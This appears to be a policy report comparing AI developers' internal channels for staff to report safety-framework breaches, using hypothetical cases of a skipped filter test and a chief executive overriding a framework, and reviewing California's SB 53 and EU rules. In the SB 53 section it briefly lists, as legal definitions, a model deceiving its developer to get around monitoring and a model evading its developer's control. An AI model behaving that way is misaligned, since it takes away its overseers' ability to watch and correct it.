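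If Compliance treats the engineer's report as one of misconduct, it should acknowledge the report by Wednesday 4 March. Someone checks that the proposed investigator has no conflict of interest. The investigator then gathers documents, interviews the launch team and finds an email in which the launch manager admits that the test is not complete but goes ahead with the launch to meet a deadline. The email supports a finding that the manager violated policy, and OpenAI can consider discipline and a change to its launch process. The engineer should have an update by 1 April, though perhaps not the full outcome, because OpenAI protects the privacy of the people it investigates.

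If Compliance treats the same report as a safety concern, it asks experts on the filter whether the right people had enough information when they approved the launch. No deadline applies. The experts might reply that the new filter closely resembles the old one and that the launch team was comfortable with the risk. Compliance could then conclude that the decision had involved the appropriate people, close the case, and tell the engineer that the review was over. The email might never be found, because nobody was assigned to look for it.

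The choice between the two depends on whether someone skipped the test intentionally, which the engineer cannot know because she has seen only a gap in the test records. Somebody would have to read the launch team's messages and question its members to find out, and OpenAI promises that kind of fact-finding only for misconduct. Compliance may therefore have to decide whether the breach was intentional before anyone has gathered the evidence.

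OpenAI asks staff to report what they saw even if they are unsure whether it is misconduct. The engineer would probably do best to mention any sign that the launch team knew about the test, and to ask Compliance how it has classified her report. The policy has no appeal procedure if she disagrees with the answer.

A breach of OpenAI's own AI policies must be intentional to count as misconduct, but any violation of a law on AI safety counts. The policy tells staff that they can report the company's violations of California's frontier AI law to the state's attorney general. If skipping the test violated that law, the engineer's report should go to an investigator even if the omission was an accident.

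Suppose instead that somebody forgot to run the test and no law applied. Compliance would have no decision to review. Its sensible response would be to tell the people in charge, who could run the test immediately or make an informed decision to leave the model available without it. Either choice might be reasonable, but the review could end there without anyone recording that OpenAI had failed to comply with its framework. A director who later asked how many breaches investigators had confirmed might then be correctly told that there were none.

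### OpenAI's reason for the split

OpenAI argues that safety concerns are often best discussed in the ordinary course of work because resolving them can be "a high context endeavor". An employment investigator can work out who falsified an expense claim, but probably not whether a filter that misses 2 per cent of dangerous requests is good enough. Researchers can disagree about that without any of them having done something wrong. If every such disagreement led to interviews and possible discipline, people would probably be more guarded in meetings, and some risks would go unmentioned.

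This is a good reason to keep disagreements about safety away from misconduct investigators, but a much weaker reason to keep breaches of the framework away from them, since investigators can usually check logs to see whether a promised test took place. OpenAI has put both in the same category and handles them through the process suited to disagreements.

The word "intentional" is easier to defend. An engineer who forgets a test has made a mistake, and if OpenAI called it misconduct, her colleagues might start to conceal their own mistakes. But the company can establish what happened without trying to punish anyone. It could give every report of noncompliance a conflict check, proper fact-finding and an update within 30 days, and consider discipline only if the facts suggested intent. Compliance would then no longer have to guess the motive when a report arrived.

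Some reports would still be hard to classify. If OpenAI had promised "appropriate" testing of its filter and the launch team had run a short test, an investigator would need technical advice to judge whether that was enough. The present policy doesn't rule out seeking such advice.

### Where an escalated concern goes

Compliance can pass a safety concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the SSC "as appropriate", but OpenAI does not explain which concerns should go where. The SAG advises leadership on safety decisions under the Preparedness Framework, so a concern about a launch might go back to the people who advised on it. Even if they changed their minds, leadership could overrule them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove leadership's power to overrule the SAG.

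The SSC is better placed to handle a concern about a decision by senior executives because it is a board committee. But OpenAI gives staff no stated way to reach it directly. The company told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that employees could submit reports to a board member or committee, but neither version of the policy lists one as a channel. The engineer would have to persuade Compliance to escalate her concern, and AIWI found it unclear how independent Compliance is of executives.

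A direct route would need limits, because directors could not usefully examine every complaint about a biased output. OpenAI could reserve it for alleged breaches of the Preparedness Framework that involve a senior executive, or for those that Compliance has not resolved within a fixed number of days.

### What OpenAI's ban on retaliation covers

OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who makes a report, whichever track the report takes. It defines retaliation as adverse action taken because an employee used her rights under the policy, or to discourage her or others from raising concerns. The second part would cover a manager who took a reporter off a project as a warning to the rest of the team. OpenAI's examples include dismissal, demotion, reduced responsibilities, harassment and a pattern of deliberate isolation. Anthropic's reporting policy has its own list of retaliatory acts, but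 at either company a dispute is likely to be about why a manager took one of the listed actions.

OpenAI excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation, and ISO has a similar exclusion. Without one, an employee could block a deserved poor review by filing a report the week before. The wording leaves unclear whether "honest" applies to performance management as well as feedback. OpenAI should say that it does, so that the ban clearly covers retaliation carried out through the normal review process.

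How the original report is classified can also affect who is protected. OpenAI protects people who raise a concern, help a colleague raise one, take part in an investigation or refuse to participate in misconduct. Suppose Compliance is reviewing the missing test as a safety concern and asks a second engineer what he knows. He did not raise the concern or help raise it, and OpenAI has said that the review is not a formal investigation. He could reasonably argue that the ban on retaliation still protects him, since retaliating against him would discourage others from speaking. Adding a sentence to the policy that extends protection to people who take part in safety reviews would make this explicit.

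Good faith also means something slightly different for each kind of report. Someone who alleges misconduct must reasonably believe that it may have occurred, while someone who raises a safety concern must reasonably believe that it "needs to be further addressed". If the launch team has already discussed the missing test and moved on, a hostile manager might claim that the engineer had no good reason to pursue it. She could reasonably answer that OpenAI specifically invites staff to escalate concerns that discussion hasn't resolved.

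The policy treats retaliation as misconduct, so an employee who reports it gets a conflict check, an investigation and an update within 30 days, even if the safety concern that led to the retaliation got none of these. OpenAI may also contact the employee 30 to 45 days after closing a retaliation case to ask whether they need support. It doesn't promise this follow-up after an ordinary safety review, and even when it does follow up, a manager could wait to retaliate until the next round of performance reviews.

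### What a reporter stands to lose

Most OpenAI staff work at will, as Transformer noted, so the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason, provided it does not break a specific law. Dismissed employees also usually lose their unvested equity, the part of a grant they have not yet worked long enough to earn. The 2024 reforms ended the threat to vested equity but did not change this.

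Suppose the engineer joined with a $4 million grant vesting evenly over four years, and OpenAI dismisses her after 18 months. She has earned 18/48 of the grant, or $1.5 million, and loses the remaining $2.5 million. OpenAI would not need a special clause to take this money, because her shares would stop vesting when her job ended. If she had put the chance of dismissal at only 5 per cent before reporting, her expected loss would have been $125,000, with no payment for reporting to offset it. She might still report because she thought it was right, but a sentence forbidding retaliation would have to be very credible to remove her worry about losing the money.

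Specific laws limit the company's freedom to dismiss an employee for some reports. These laws usually protect people who report violations of law, but a dangerous decision may be legal. LawAI, a legal research organisation, considers it all too plausible that AI development will create risks that no existing law clearly prohibits. An employee who reports such a risk may have little protection except the company's promise.

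### Proof of motive, and who judges it

To show that OpenAI broke its promise, an employee normally has to show why someone acted against her. She might point to the timing, a sudden change in her reviews, or a colleague who did the same thing without consequences. If she reported anonymously, she also has to show that her manager knew or guessed that she had made the report. The manager may have another explanation. OpenAI said the three safety researchers it dismissed in autumn 2026 had violated clear policies on sensitive information, while one of them called the firing pretextual, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

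Gathering evidence for a report can provide that other explanation. OpenAI's examples of misconduct include mishandling restricted data, using unapproved communication channels, and taking documents outside its computer systems "unless protected by law". Suppose the engineer photographs the test records with her own phone to upload them to the Integrity Line without using a company laptop. She may have broken a security rule to report a breach of the safety framework. The company needs these rules because a stolen model design could be extremely valuable. But it could also state what evidence employees may collect for an internal report and how to submit it, which would leave less room for later disputes about an employee's or manager's motives.

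She might try to enforce the promise in court as part of her employment contract. OpenAI's wording helps her somewhat because it refers to employees' "rights under this policy" and promises without qualification to protect them from retaliation. But AIWI warns that internal policies create no enforceable rights unless the company says so explicitly and does not disclaim them in its employment contracts. American technology companies routinely include at-will disclaimers that preserve management's discretion. OpenAI does not describe its anti-retaliation promise as a contract term, and it can drop protections when it revises the policy, as it did with the ban on identifying anonymous reporters.

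Even if a court found the promise binding, the policy does not specify what OpenAI would owe an employee who suffered retaliation. OpenAI threatens people who retaliate with discipline up to dismissal, but it does not promise their victims reinstatement, compensation or restored equity. In its 2025 survey answers, it likewise selected disciplinary consequences, but not concrete remedies for whistleblowers or a documented procedure for investigating their claims. The 2026 policy now provides a procedure, under which retaliation complaints go to misconduct investigators who work for OpenAI and agree the outcome with one of its managers.

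The promise still has some value, because Compliance can use it to challenge a demotion without showing that the demotion was illegal, and managers know they could lose their jobs for retaliating. Its value to a reporter depends on whether OpenAI's staff are willing to enforce it against a senior colleague. OpenAI could make her less dependent on them by writing the promise into employment contracts and letting an outside arbitrator decide disputed cases. If it also let a dismissed reporter's equity continue to vest until the arbitrator ruled, she would not have to risk $2.5 million on the company's judgement of its own conduct.

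## Reporting clauses at other developers, and who should receive reports

Anthropic and OpenAI have published the policies under which staff can report a breach of the safety framework. The Future of Life Institute looked for public policies at nine developers until early June 2026 and found none at the other seven. An engineer at one of those seven who discovers a skipped test may be able to rely on a clause in the framework, a general misconduct hotline that might not accept her report, or only what the company tells its staff privately.

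### The provisions compared

Of the seven, only Meta's current framework has a clause on reporting breaches, and it describes a procedure that Meta was still developing. xAI had a clause until June 2026. Google and Alibaba have general codes of conduct. For Google and xAI, some details come only from the companies' answers to a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (marked "survey" below), and outsiders cannot check them against the internal policies. For Mistral and the Chinese developers, "none found" means that the Institute's search found no rules, though staff may know of some that are not public.

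| Developer | Clause on framework breaches | What staff can report | Anonymous option | Recipient | Notice to the board | Retaliation pledge | Reports to authorities | Date of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | In the RSP and a separate policy | Breaches of the RSP | Yes | A choice that includes the RSO and another executive; a director if the RSO's conduct is at issue | Quarterly, on all reports | Yes | Right explained in the policy | July 2026 (RSP); February 2026 (policy) |
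| OpenAI | In a company-wide reporting policy | Framework breaches, other safety concerns, misconduct | Yes | Several channels; Compliance reviews safety concerns | Possible | Yes | Allowed at any time | January 2026 |
| Google | None in the framework's governance section | Framework breaches, among others (survey) | Yes (survey) | Various, under the code of conduct | None found | Yes | Protected (survey) | April 2026 (framework) |
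| Meta | Yes, for a planned procedure | Framework breaches and catastrophic dangers (planned); breaches of law or any policy (hotline) | Planned; "in many cases" on the hotline | Governance function, Chief AI Officer, Director of Alignment and Risk (planned) | None in the clause | Yes | None in the clause | Undated (framework); December 2025 (code) |
| xAI | Removed | Violations of law (survey) | Yes (survey) | Manager, Legal or human resources (survey) | None found | Yes (survey) | Protected (survey) | June 2026 (framework) |
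| Alibaba | No published framework | Breaches of law, its code or related policies | None found | Compliance Officer | None found | Yes | None found | 2014 filing |
| Mistral | No full framework published | "Potential issues or fraud concerns" | Yes, for "users" | None found | None found | None found | None found | Undated |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai | No published framework | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found | None |

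Microsoft and Amazon also have safety frameworks, but the Institute did not grade them, so their absence here is not evidence that they lack a reporting clause. The Institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as large companies that are open about their internal reporting systems, and notes that such companies publish annual statistics. A company-wide count of reports at Microsoft would reveal little about its AI work unless Microsoft counted reports about its framework separately.

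### Which breaches a general hotline will take

Meta already runs a hotline called SpeakUp. In its Code of Conduct, Meta (2025) asks everyone who works for it, including contractors, to report suspected violations of the law, the Code or any company policy. A safety framework is presumably a company policy, but intake staff who mostly see harassment and expense claims could easily decide that a missing evaluation is a matter for the research team.

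xAI's hotline looks narrower. In the 2025 survey, the company selected only violations of laws and regulations as covered by its policy, and left unselected the options for breaches of a safety framework and for pressure to compromise safety standards. An engineer might conclude that her report about a skipped test did not qualify. But METR notes that SB 53, California's frontier AI law, makes a large developer's framework commitments legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A skipped test could therefore be a violation of law, and a hotline for violations of law should accept it. The engineer would have to know this, as would the person who opens her report. The company could spare them both the legal research by listing the framework among the things staff can report.

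Meta's Code also requires managers to promptly report any potential violation of company policy that they learn of. An employee who asks her manager about a possible breach of Meta's framework may therefore trigger a report whether she wants one or not, whereas an employee at Anthropic can ask informally without making a report. Meta's rule makes it less likely that a concern raised informally will go no further, but it could also discourage people from asking.

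Meta also requires staff to take part in investigations when asked and to answer every question fully and truthfully, and those who don't can be disciplined. Suppose four engineers knew about a skipped test and one of them reported it anonymously through SpeakUp. If an investigator asked each of them whether they had filed the report, the engineer who had would have to identify herself or break the Code. Meta could prevent this by forbidding investigators to ask that question.

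### What Google leaves out and xAI took out

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one paragraph on governance, which mentions "legal, compliance, and safety reviews with escalation procedures" but does not explain how an individual could start one. Google told the Future of Life Institute that internal policies cover breaches of the framework, so a Google DeepMind engineer may well have a good channel. She would have to find it on the company's internal pages, which someone considering a job at Google could not see.

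Staff reports could usefully inform Google's reviews of its framework. Google reviews the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its adherence has been "materially undermined". The review covers whether Google followed the framework, and the results go to the appropriate corporate governance bodies. A substantiated report of a skipped test would be an obvious ground for an early review, provided that the people who handle hotline reports pass it to those who schedule reviews. Google has not published a procedure for doing this.

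xAI moved in the opposite direction from Meta. In the December 2025 edition of its framework, xAI (2025) allowed employees to "anonymously report concerns about nonadherence, with protections from retaliation". It named no recipient, but an employee could at least quote the sentence to a hostile manager. Another sentence noted that employees had whistleblower protections if they warned government agencies of imminent threats to public safety.

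The edition that took effect on 30 June 2026 omits both sentences. In it, xAI (2026) lists "employee escalation" among the ways it may learn of a critical incident or an imminent threat. A skipped test is not a critical incident or an imminent threat, at least until something goes wrong. The company also mentions anonymous reporting channels as a possible way to gather information about models already on the market, but it relies on legal and compliance reviews to check that its own staff follow the framework.

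xAI may still have a channel, since California law separately requires large developers to have one, but the change affects what the company has promised. If framework commitments are binding in the way METR describes, xAI could have faced a fine for breaking its old commitment on retaliation. A promise in an unpublished staff policy would not carry that risk, and the company could withdraw it without the public noticing. A former engineer has sued xAI, claiming it fired him in September 2025 for repeatedly complaining to his supervisors about safety, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). No court has yet ruled on his claim.

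### Meta's choice of recipients

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* has the most detailed new clause. Under the planned procedure, employees could report noncompliance confidentially or anonymously, and Meta would give them regular updates and protect people who report in good faith. In these respects the plan compares well with the policies at Anthropic and OpenAI.

Its weakness is who receives the reports. Every report would ultimately go to Meta's internal governance function, its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. The Chief AI Officer and the Director also assign each model the risk level that determines its safeguards. Either of them can then judge the remaining risk acceptable, and the Chief AI Officer approves deployments. The Director carries out the risk assessments, writes the public reports on them and maintains the framework. Almost any serious breach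 would involve a decision that one of these two had made or supervised, and the clause provides no other route for reporting it.

The governance function is better placed to receive reports, because it reviews risk management across the company and oversees compliance by product teams. Meta says it gives this team sufficient access and resources. But if all three recipients see the same report, the other two, both senior executives, would have read any allegation against them before the governance team investigated it.

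An employee who noticed this could instead use SpeakUp or go to Internal Audit, which Meta's Code lists as a recipient for any concern. Auditors commonly report to a committee of directors, so Internal Audit may be the best route for a report about Meta's AI leadership.

### A chief executive overrides the framework

The choice of recipient matters most when the person accused leads the company. Suppose a developer's framework forbids the release of any model above a set level of biological capability until a filter has passed a test. The evaluators place a new model above that level, and the filter fails the test. On Monday the chief executive tells the safety officer to approve the release anyway, because a competitor will launch on Thursday, and the officer signs. An evaluator who saw their messages reports the decision on Tuesday.

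Ideally, reports would go to someone who understands what a failed filter means, does not depend on the chief executive for a job, can stop Thursday's launch, and can keep details of the model and the filter secret, but no single candidate meets all four conditions.

The safety officer would understand the report fastest. He already has access to the evaluation results, so sending him the report would not reveal any new confidential information. If the team had just forgotten the test, he could have it running within hours. But in this case he signed the approval. He could withdraw it, but he would have to defy the person he gave in to the day before.

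If the officer had refused to sign and the chief executive had launched anyway, the officer would be the evaluator's best ally, because he would have a record of his refusal and the standing to explain it to the directors. The evaluator may not know whether he signed, so she is safer reporting to someone who can question him as a witness before deciding whether to trust him with the case.

### Compliance and Legal

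Compliance staff know how to take a statement and keep a case record, and they can preserve the chief executive's messages before anyone deletes them. They may not understand the filter, but they hardly need to in this case. The filter failed a test that the framework required it to pass, so the dispute is about who decided to go ahead. For harder questions, Compliance can ask technical experts. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing staff may consult internal AI experts under confidentiality safeguards, with case details hidden where necessary.

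Compliance heads may lack the independence and power to act on reports. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a call for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, asks whether a company's executives or its board oversee the people who handle reports. A compliance head would take a large personal risk by asking for a launch to stop if the chief executive sets her pay and can dismiss her. A board committee could reduce that risk by keeping the power to appoint and dismiss her, but she would still need somebody else to stop the launch.

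There are good reasons to send the report to Legal. A company's lawyers work for the company, not its chief executive. If a lawyer knows that an executive is breaking the law in a way likely to cause the company serious harm, American professional rules generally require the lawyer to report it to someone more senior, and to the board if necessary. Since California can fine a developer for breaching its own framework, the override could well trigger that duty. Lawyers are also used to handling confidential information, and a court usually cannot force the company to disclose the legal advice it received.

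But a lawyer who is trying to limit the company's liability may prefer that nobody write the problem down. Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, told the US Senate Judiciary Committee in written answers that Meta's lawyers said he could not run some studies because it would be "risky" for the company to know the results, and that they controlled who inside the company could see his findings. Meta disputes the allegations, and his research concerned harm to users of its products, not its AI framework, but his account still describes a real conflict of interest. A lawyer who receives the evaluator's report on Tuesday might advise the chief executive to delay the launch, or might advise everyone to stop discussing the failed test by email. Either could be good advice from the company's point of view. Legal should therefore advise the investigators on the law, while somebody else holds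 the file and decides what to examine.

### A board committee

The directors are the only people inside the company with authority over the chief executive. A committee of them could order a delay, commission an investigation and, in the end, recommend a new chief executive. Directors also need less technical knowledge than usual in a case like this one, because someone who cannot assess a biological filter can still read "fail" in a test record and ask why the launch is going ahead.

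Several things limit this power. Committees often meet only a few times a year, so a report held for the next meeting would arrive long after Thursday. Directors also rely on management to explain what they review, and here the report is about management. Above all, directors may have formal authority that they cannot safely use. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairs the board and controls most of the shareholder votes, so he could replace directors who overruled him. At Google, the Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the company's executives.

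Even at companies with more independent boards, the evaluator may not have a clear route to a director. Anthropic guarantees that a report will reach a director only if it concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer's conduct. The evaluator's case qualifies because the officer signed. If the chief executive had bypassed him, the breach would be worse, but the wording would not clearly guarantee that her report reached a director. At OpenAI she could bypass Compliance, since the company told the Future of Life Institute that staff can report to a board member or committee. The Institute also says OpenAI's current policy has a separate channel for reports about senior executives. But the policy's own list of channels names no director, so she might have to find out whom to contact.

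A committee could not investigate every complaint about an AI model, and if it tried, it would soon stop reading them carefully. It makes sense for a committee to receive a small class of cases if it has its own budget for outside investigators and one named member who can act between meetings.

### An ombudsperson or an outside body

"Ombudsperson" usually means a neutral adviser outside the management hierarchy who hears concerns in confidence and helps people decide what to do with them. The Future of Life Institute instead uses the term for a hotline that an outside vendor runs. The vendor does not normally give advice or judge allegations.

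The adviser would be useful to someone who has just read an alarming exchange between two powerful people. She could explain which committee member to approach, or approach that person herself without naming the evaluator. She would need only an outline of the problem, so few secrets would be at risk. But an ombudsperson typically has no power to investigate or decide anything, and she could not stop the launch. If talking to her did not count as making a report, the company could have no record of any objection by Thursday. The evaluator should ask her for advice and still file the report.

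An outside body would be the most independent recipient. *A Right to Warn* calls for anonymous reports to reach the board, regulators and "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise" (quoted by AIWI). An organisation that specialises in testing AI models would understand the failed filter as well as the safety officer does, and the chief executive could not fire its staff.

The drawbacks are that the organisation might learn dangerous information and would have little power to act on it. The report might reveal an unreleased model's capabilities and the exact weakness in a filter meant to prevent biological attacks. The company could reduce the risk of a leak by vetting a few of the organisation's staff in advance and letting them inspect the evidence on its own systems. Reviewers who already work inside a developer for a few weeks at a time would be natural candidates.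 But they could only advise a delay, unless the company had agreed beforehand to wait for their answer. They might also depend on the company for future access or fees, which would give them a reason to soften their criticism. A public authority has no such reason and may have legal powers, but it is unlikely to understand the problem and act on it within two days.

### Sending one report to two people

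Since each candidate lacks something, companies tend to name several. It then matters a great deal whether they get the report one after another or at the same time. Suppose each of two recipients has a one in five chance of burying a report about the chief executive. If the first has to forward it to the second, who decides whether to tell the directors, it reaches the directors only if neither buries it. The chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. If both receive it at once and either can tell the directors, it fails only if both bury it, so its chance of getting through is 1 − (0.2 × 0.2), or 96 per cent.

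The 96 per cent figure applies only if the two recipients decide independently. If both report to the chief executive, the chief executive could silence both. If they always act alike, the chance is 80 per cent, the same as with one recipient. Meta's plan to send every report to three recipients therefore offers less protection than three independent recipients would, because the Director of Alignment and Risk works under the Chief AI Officer.

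A sensible arrangement would send ordinary reports to Compliance, which would investigate with help from an evaluator on an unrelated team. Reports about decisions by top management would go to both Compliance and a named director, who would have standing authority to hold a launch for a few days. If the committee had not decided by a fixed date, the case would go to a vetted outside organisation. The power to delay would need limits, because a week's delay at a large developer could be very expensive and someone inside the company with ties to a rival might try to cause one. The director could use it only if a required test was missing from the records or recorded as failed. In the example, checking that would take minutes. If the filter had passed and somebody had logged the result late, the launch could still go ahead on Thursday.

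The company also needs a way to recognise reports about decisions made by senior staff. Existing policies mostly leave this to the reporter, who has to know whose conduct is at issue. Whoever runs the hotline could instead check who approved the launch, and copy in the director if the safety officer or anyone more senior had signed off on it. A report from an evaluator who knew about the failed test but had never seen the chief executive's message would then reach the same director.

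## Rules that require a channel, and whether staff must report internally first

California requires the largest AI developers to run an internal process for anonymous reports about severe AI risks. The European Union (EU) requires companies with 50 or more workers to run a channel for reports about breaches of certain EU laws. Its voluntary code for AI developers has looser provisions on reporting. None of these rules requires staff to report internally before going to an authority.

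### California's anonymous process

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires every "large frontier developer" to provide a reasonable internal process for anonymous reports. The term covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026. That month, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* named OpenAI as the only company publicly known to meet both conditions. Other companies have probably met them since, because newer models tend to need more computing power.

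The process is for "covered employees", whose work includes "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include losing control of a model, if someone is injured as a result, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Someone who tests models for dangerous capabilities is clearly covered, but an engineer who maintains the researchers' tools and notices an untested model in them may not be. LawAI thinks a broad reading could cover anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might cover only part of the safety team.

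The bill's whistleblower protections do not cover contractors, although developers often hire them to attack and evaluate models. Legislators removed contractors from the protections before the bill passed, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

LawAI argues that California's general whistleblower law probably protects any employee who uses the process to report a violation of law, but a developer might not have to give every employee access. Restricting access would also make anonymous reporters easier to identify. SB 53 does not explicitly stop a company from trying to identify them, so it doesn't replace the ban that OpenAI dropped from its policy.

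### What a covered employee can report

A covered employee can report two things, if she believes in good faith that her information points to one of them. One is a violation of SB 53's transparency rules, which require a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. If the framework requires a test and nobody runs it, even by accident, the company has broken the law. A materially false statement about compliance is also a violation, unless the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

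The other is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. California Legislature definitions limit this to a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
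- It carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

California's AI law doesn't count risks from lawful federal government activity. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects to this exception because the atomic tests in Nevada were lawful and still killed people.

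The second ground lets staff report some disagreements with the framework as well as breaches of it. An engineer who thinks the framework sets its danger threshold too high has no violation to report, but she can use the process if she believes that a launch creates a danger of this kind. She would have to consider probabilities and casualty numbers that nobody can estimate well. LawAI worries that this will deter people from reporting, and notes that under the law's wording a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify.

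SB 53 requires only good faith for an anonymous internal report, but its ban on retaliation applies when the employee has "reasonable cause to believe" that her information shows a danger or a violation. An employee with an honest but poorly founded suspicion could therefore use the reporting process without being protected by that ban.

### Updates, directors and accused officers

The developer must update the reporter every month on the status of its investigation and what it has done in response. Since the reporter may be anonymous, the company in practice needs a two-way mailbox or something similar. SB 53 sets no deadline for the investigation, so a company could send "still under review" for a year. The reporter would at least know that her case was open, and she could take it elsewhere.

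The developer must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It need not share them with an officer or director whom an employee has accused of wrongdoing. If the chief executive is accused, for example, the other directors should still hear about it.

The exclusion has three limits. It removes the duty to inform the accused officer, but it doesn't forbid anyone to inform him. It covers only the quarterly sharing of reports, so under Meta's planned procedure, a report that accused the Chief AI Officer would still arrive in his inbox. It also applies only when a report accuses a particular person. If an engineer reported a missing test without knowing that an executive had waived it, the exclusion wouldn't cover that executive.

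A court might decide that a process isn't "reasonable" if it sends accusations to the person accused, but SB 53 does not define the word. LawAI suggests that staff might not report at all if the channel were run by the company's lawyers or by an executive who could be the subject of a report.

### The EU's directive and its code for AI developers

The European Union's *Directive 2019/1937* (2019) applies to employers in general. Member states had to write it into national law by December 2021, with two more years for the rules on companies with 50 to 249 workers. It covers only breaches of EU law in listed areas, such as financial services, product safety and privacy, so it does not cover every breach of a safety framework.

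In the European Union, a company with 50 or more workers must have a secure channel that keeps the reporter's identity confidential, and must appoint an impartial person or department to follow up. An outside vendor may run the channel but must meet the same requirements. The company must also give staff clear information on how to report to an authority. Unlike California, the EU does not guarantee an anonymous process. National law determines whether a company must follow up an anonymous report.

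The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is closer to the subject of safety frameworks but asks for less. AI developers can sign it as a way of showing that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of its safety chapter. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". The chapter then gives examples of indicators of one, joined by "and/or":

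- Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports appropriately.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff know about the channels and feel comfortable raising concerns.
- The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find, for instance by publishing it.
- The company does not retaliate against people who give competent authorities information about systemic risks that they have reasonable grounds to believe.

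Because these are examples, a signatory could presumably promote a healthy risk culture in some other way. The fourth concerns information for authorities, so it doesn't clearly protect someone who goes only to her manager. Still, the first two are unusual because they involve gathering evidence that a channel works. Together, they would help explain a year without reports, which would be much more reassuring if a survey found that staff knew about the channel and trusted it than if half of them had never heard of it.

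The chapter leaves the directive's duties in place. Its recitals cite Article 87 of the AI Act, which links the Act to the directive. The independent experts who led the drafting considered existing legal protections too limited. They asked the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the most advanced models, to open its own whistleblower channel with anonymous communication and clear rules on trade secrets.

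The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. The code remains voluntary, and a developer can try to show compliance by other means.

### Where the law asks for more than the policies

The table compares the two binding laws with the companies' published promises. For OpenAI, it shows how the company treats AI safety concerns, which it defines to include noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework.

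| | SB 53 | EU directive | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers; a company may admit others | Employees and, it seems, research partners and outside evaluators | Employees, interns, contractors and others who provide services |
| Subject | Breaches of the published framework and other SB 53 duties; catastrophic danger | Breaches of listed EU law | Breaches of the RSP | Any good-faith safety concern |
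| Anonymous reports | Required | Depends on national law | Yes | Yes |
| News for the reporter | Monthly | Acknowledgement in seven days, feedback within three months | No schedule in the RSP | Notice when the review ends |
| News for the board | Reports and responses, every quarter | None required | Updates on all reports, every quarter | Possible escalation |
| If a senior person is accused | No duty to share the report with that person | Impartial person follows up | A director receives reports about the RSO's conduct | No conflict check specified |

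The companies promise to accept reports from more people than California's SB 53 requires. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers contractors, although it asks them to go to their own employer first unless the matter is an emergency or involves OpenAI employees. Anthropic's channel also seems to be open to some outsiders, whom SB 53 does not cover.

The law requires more follow-up after a report than company policies do, and the difference is largest at OpenAI. Suppose the engineer reports on 2 March that she can find no test of the new biological filter. If she is a covered employee and the Preparedness Framework is the framework OpenAI publishes to comply with SB 53, the company must update her every month. Under the safety track in OpenAI's policy, she would hear back only when the review ended. The directors should also see her report and the company's response within a quarter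 under the law, whereas the policy lets Compliance decide whether to tell them.

SB 53 also undermines OpenAI's distinction between intentional and accidental breaches. The law requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so even forgetting to run a test that the framework requires is a violation of law, and OpenAI classes violations of law as misconduct. Yet its policy lists noncompliance with the framework as a safety concern. OpenAI may well do more in practice than its policy commits it to.

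Anthropic's quarterly updates to its board come close to what California's SB 53 requires. But the law requires the company to share the reports and its responses, so a list of case numbers and outcomes might not be enough. Anthropic also has no stated rule for leaving an accused director out of the update. For an employee who wants to report the chief executive, the lack of such a rule may matter more than how often the board gets updates.

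In the EU, OpenAI's country appendix fills some of the gaps. It makes Compliance the impartial function that oversees reports, and it extends protection to former employees, job applicants, suppliers and others. It also covers good-faith reports when the meaning of an EU law is uncertain, which helps because few engineers could tell whether a skipped test violates the AI Act. But it adds no deadlines to the safety track, so if Compliance treated a report about a breach of EU law as a safety concern, the policy would not guarantee the reporter an answer within three months.

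### Federal bills that could change the position

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could weaken the California process without mentioning it. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. The draft would have barred states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans or report incidents, and Wiblin expected it to cancel most of SB 53. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the part that overrides state law.

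If Congress cancelled the duty to publish and follow a framework but left California's employment rules alone, developers would still have to run an anonymous reporting process. But skipping a test would no longer be a violation in itself, so staff who reported it would have to argue that the omission created a catastrophic danger. Developers would no longer have to accept many of the reports they take now, including most of those an investigator could check quickly.

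The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former employees and independent contractors from retaliation for disclosing breaches of federal law, security weaknesses or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. That last category could cover a risk that no existing law forbids. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Because the bill focuses on protecting people who report, the details of a company's internal process would still depend on state law and the company's own choices.

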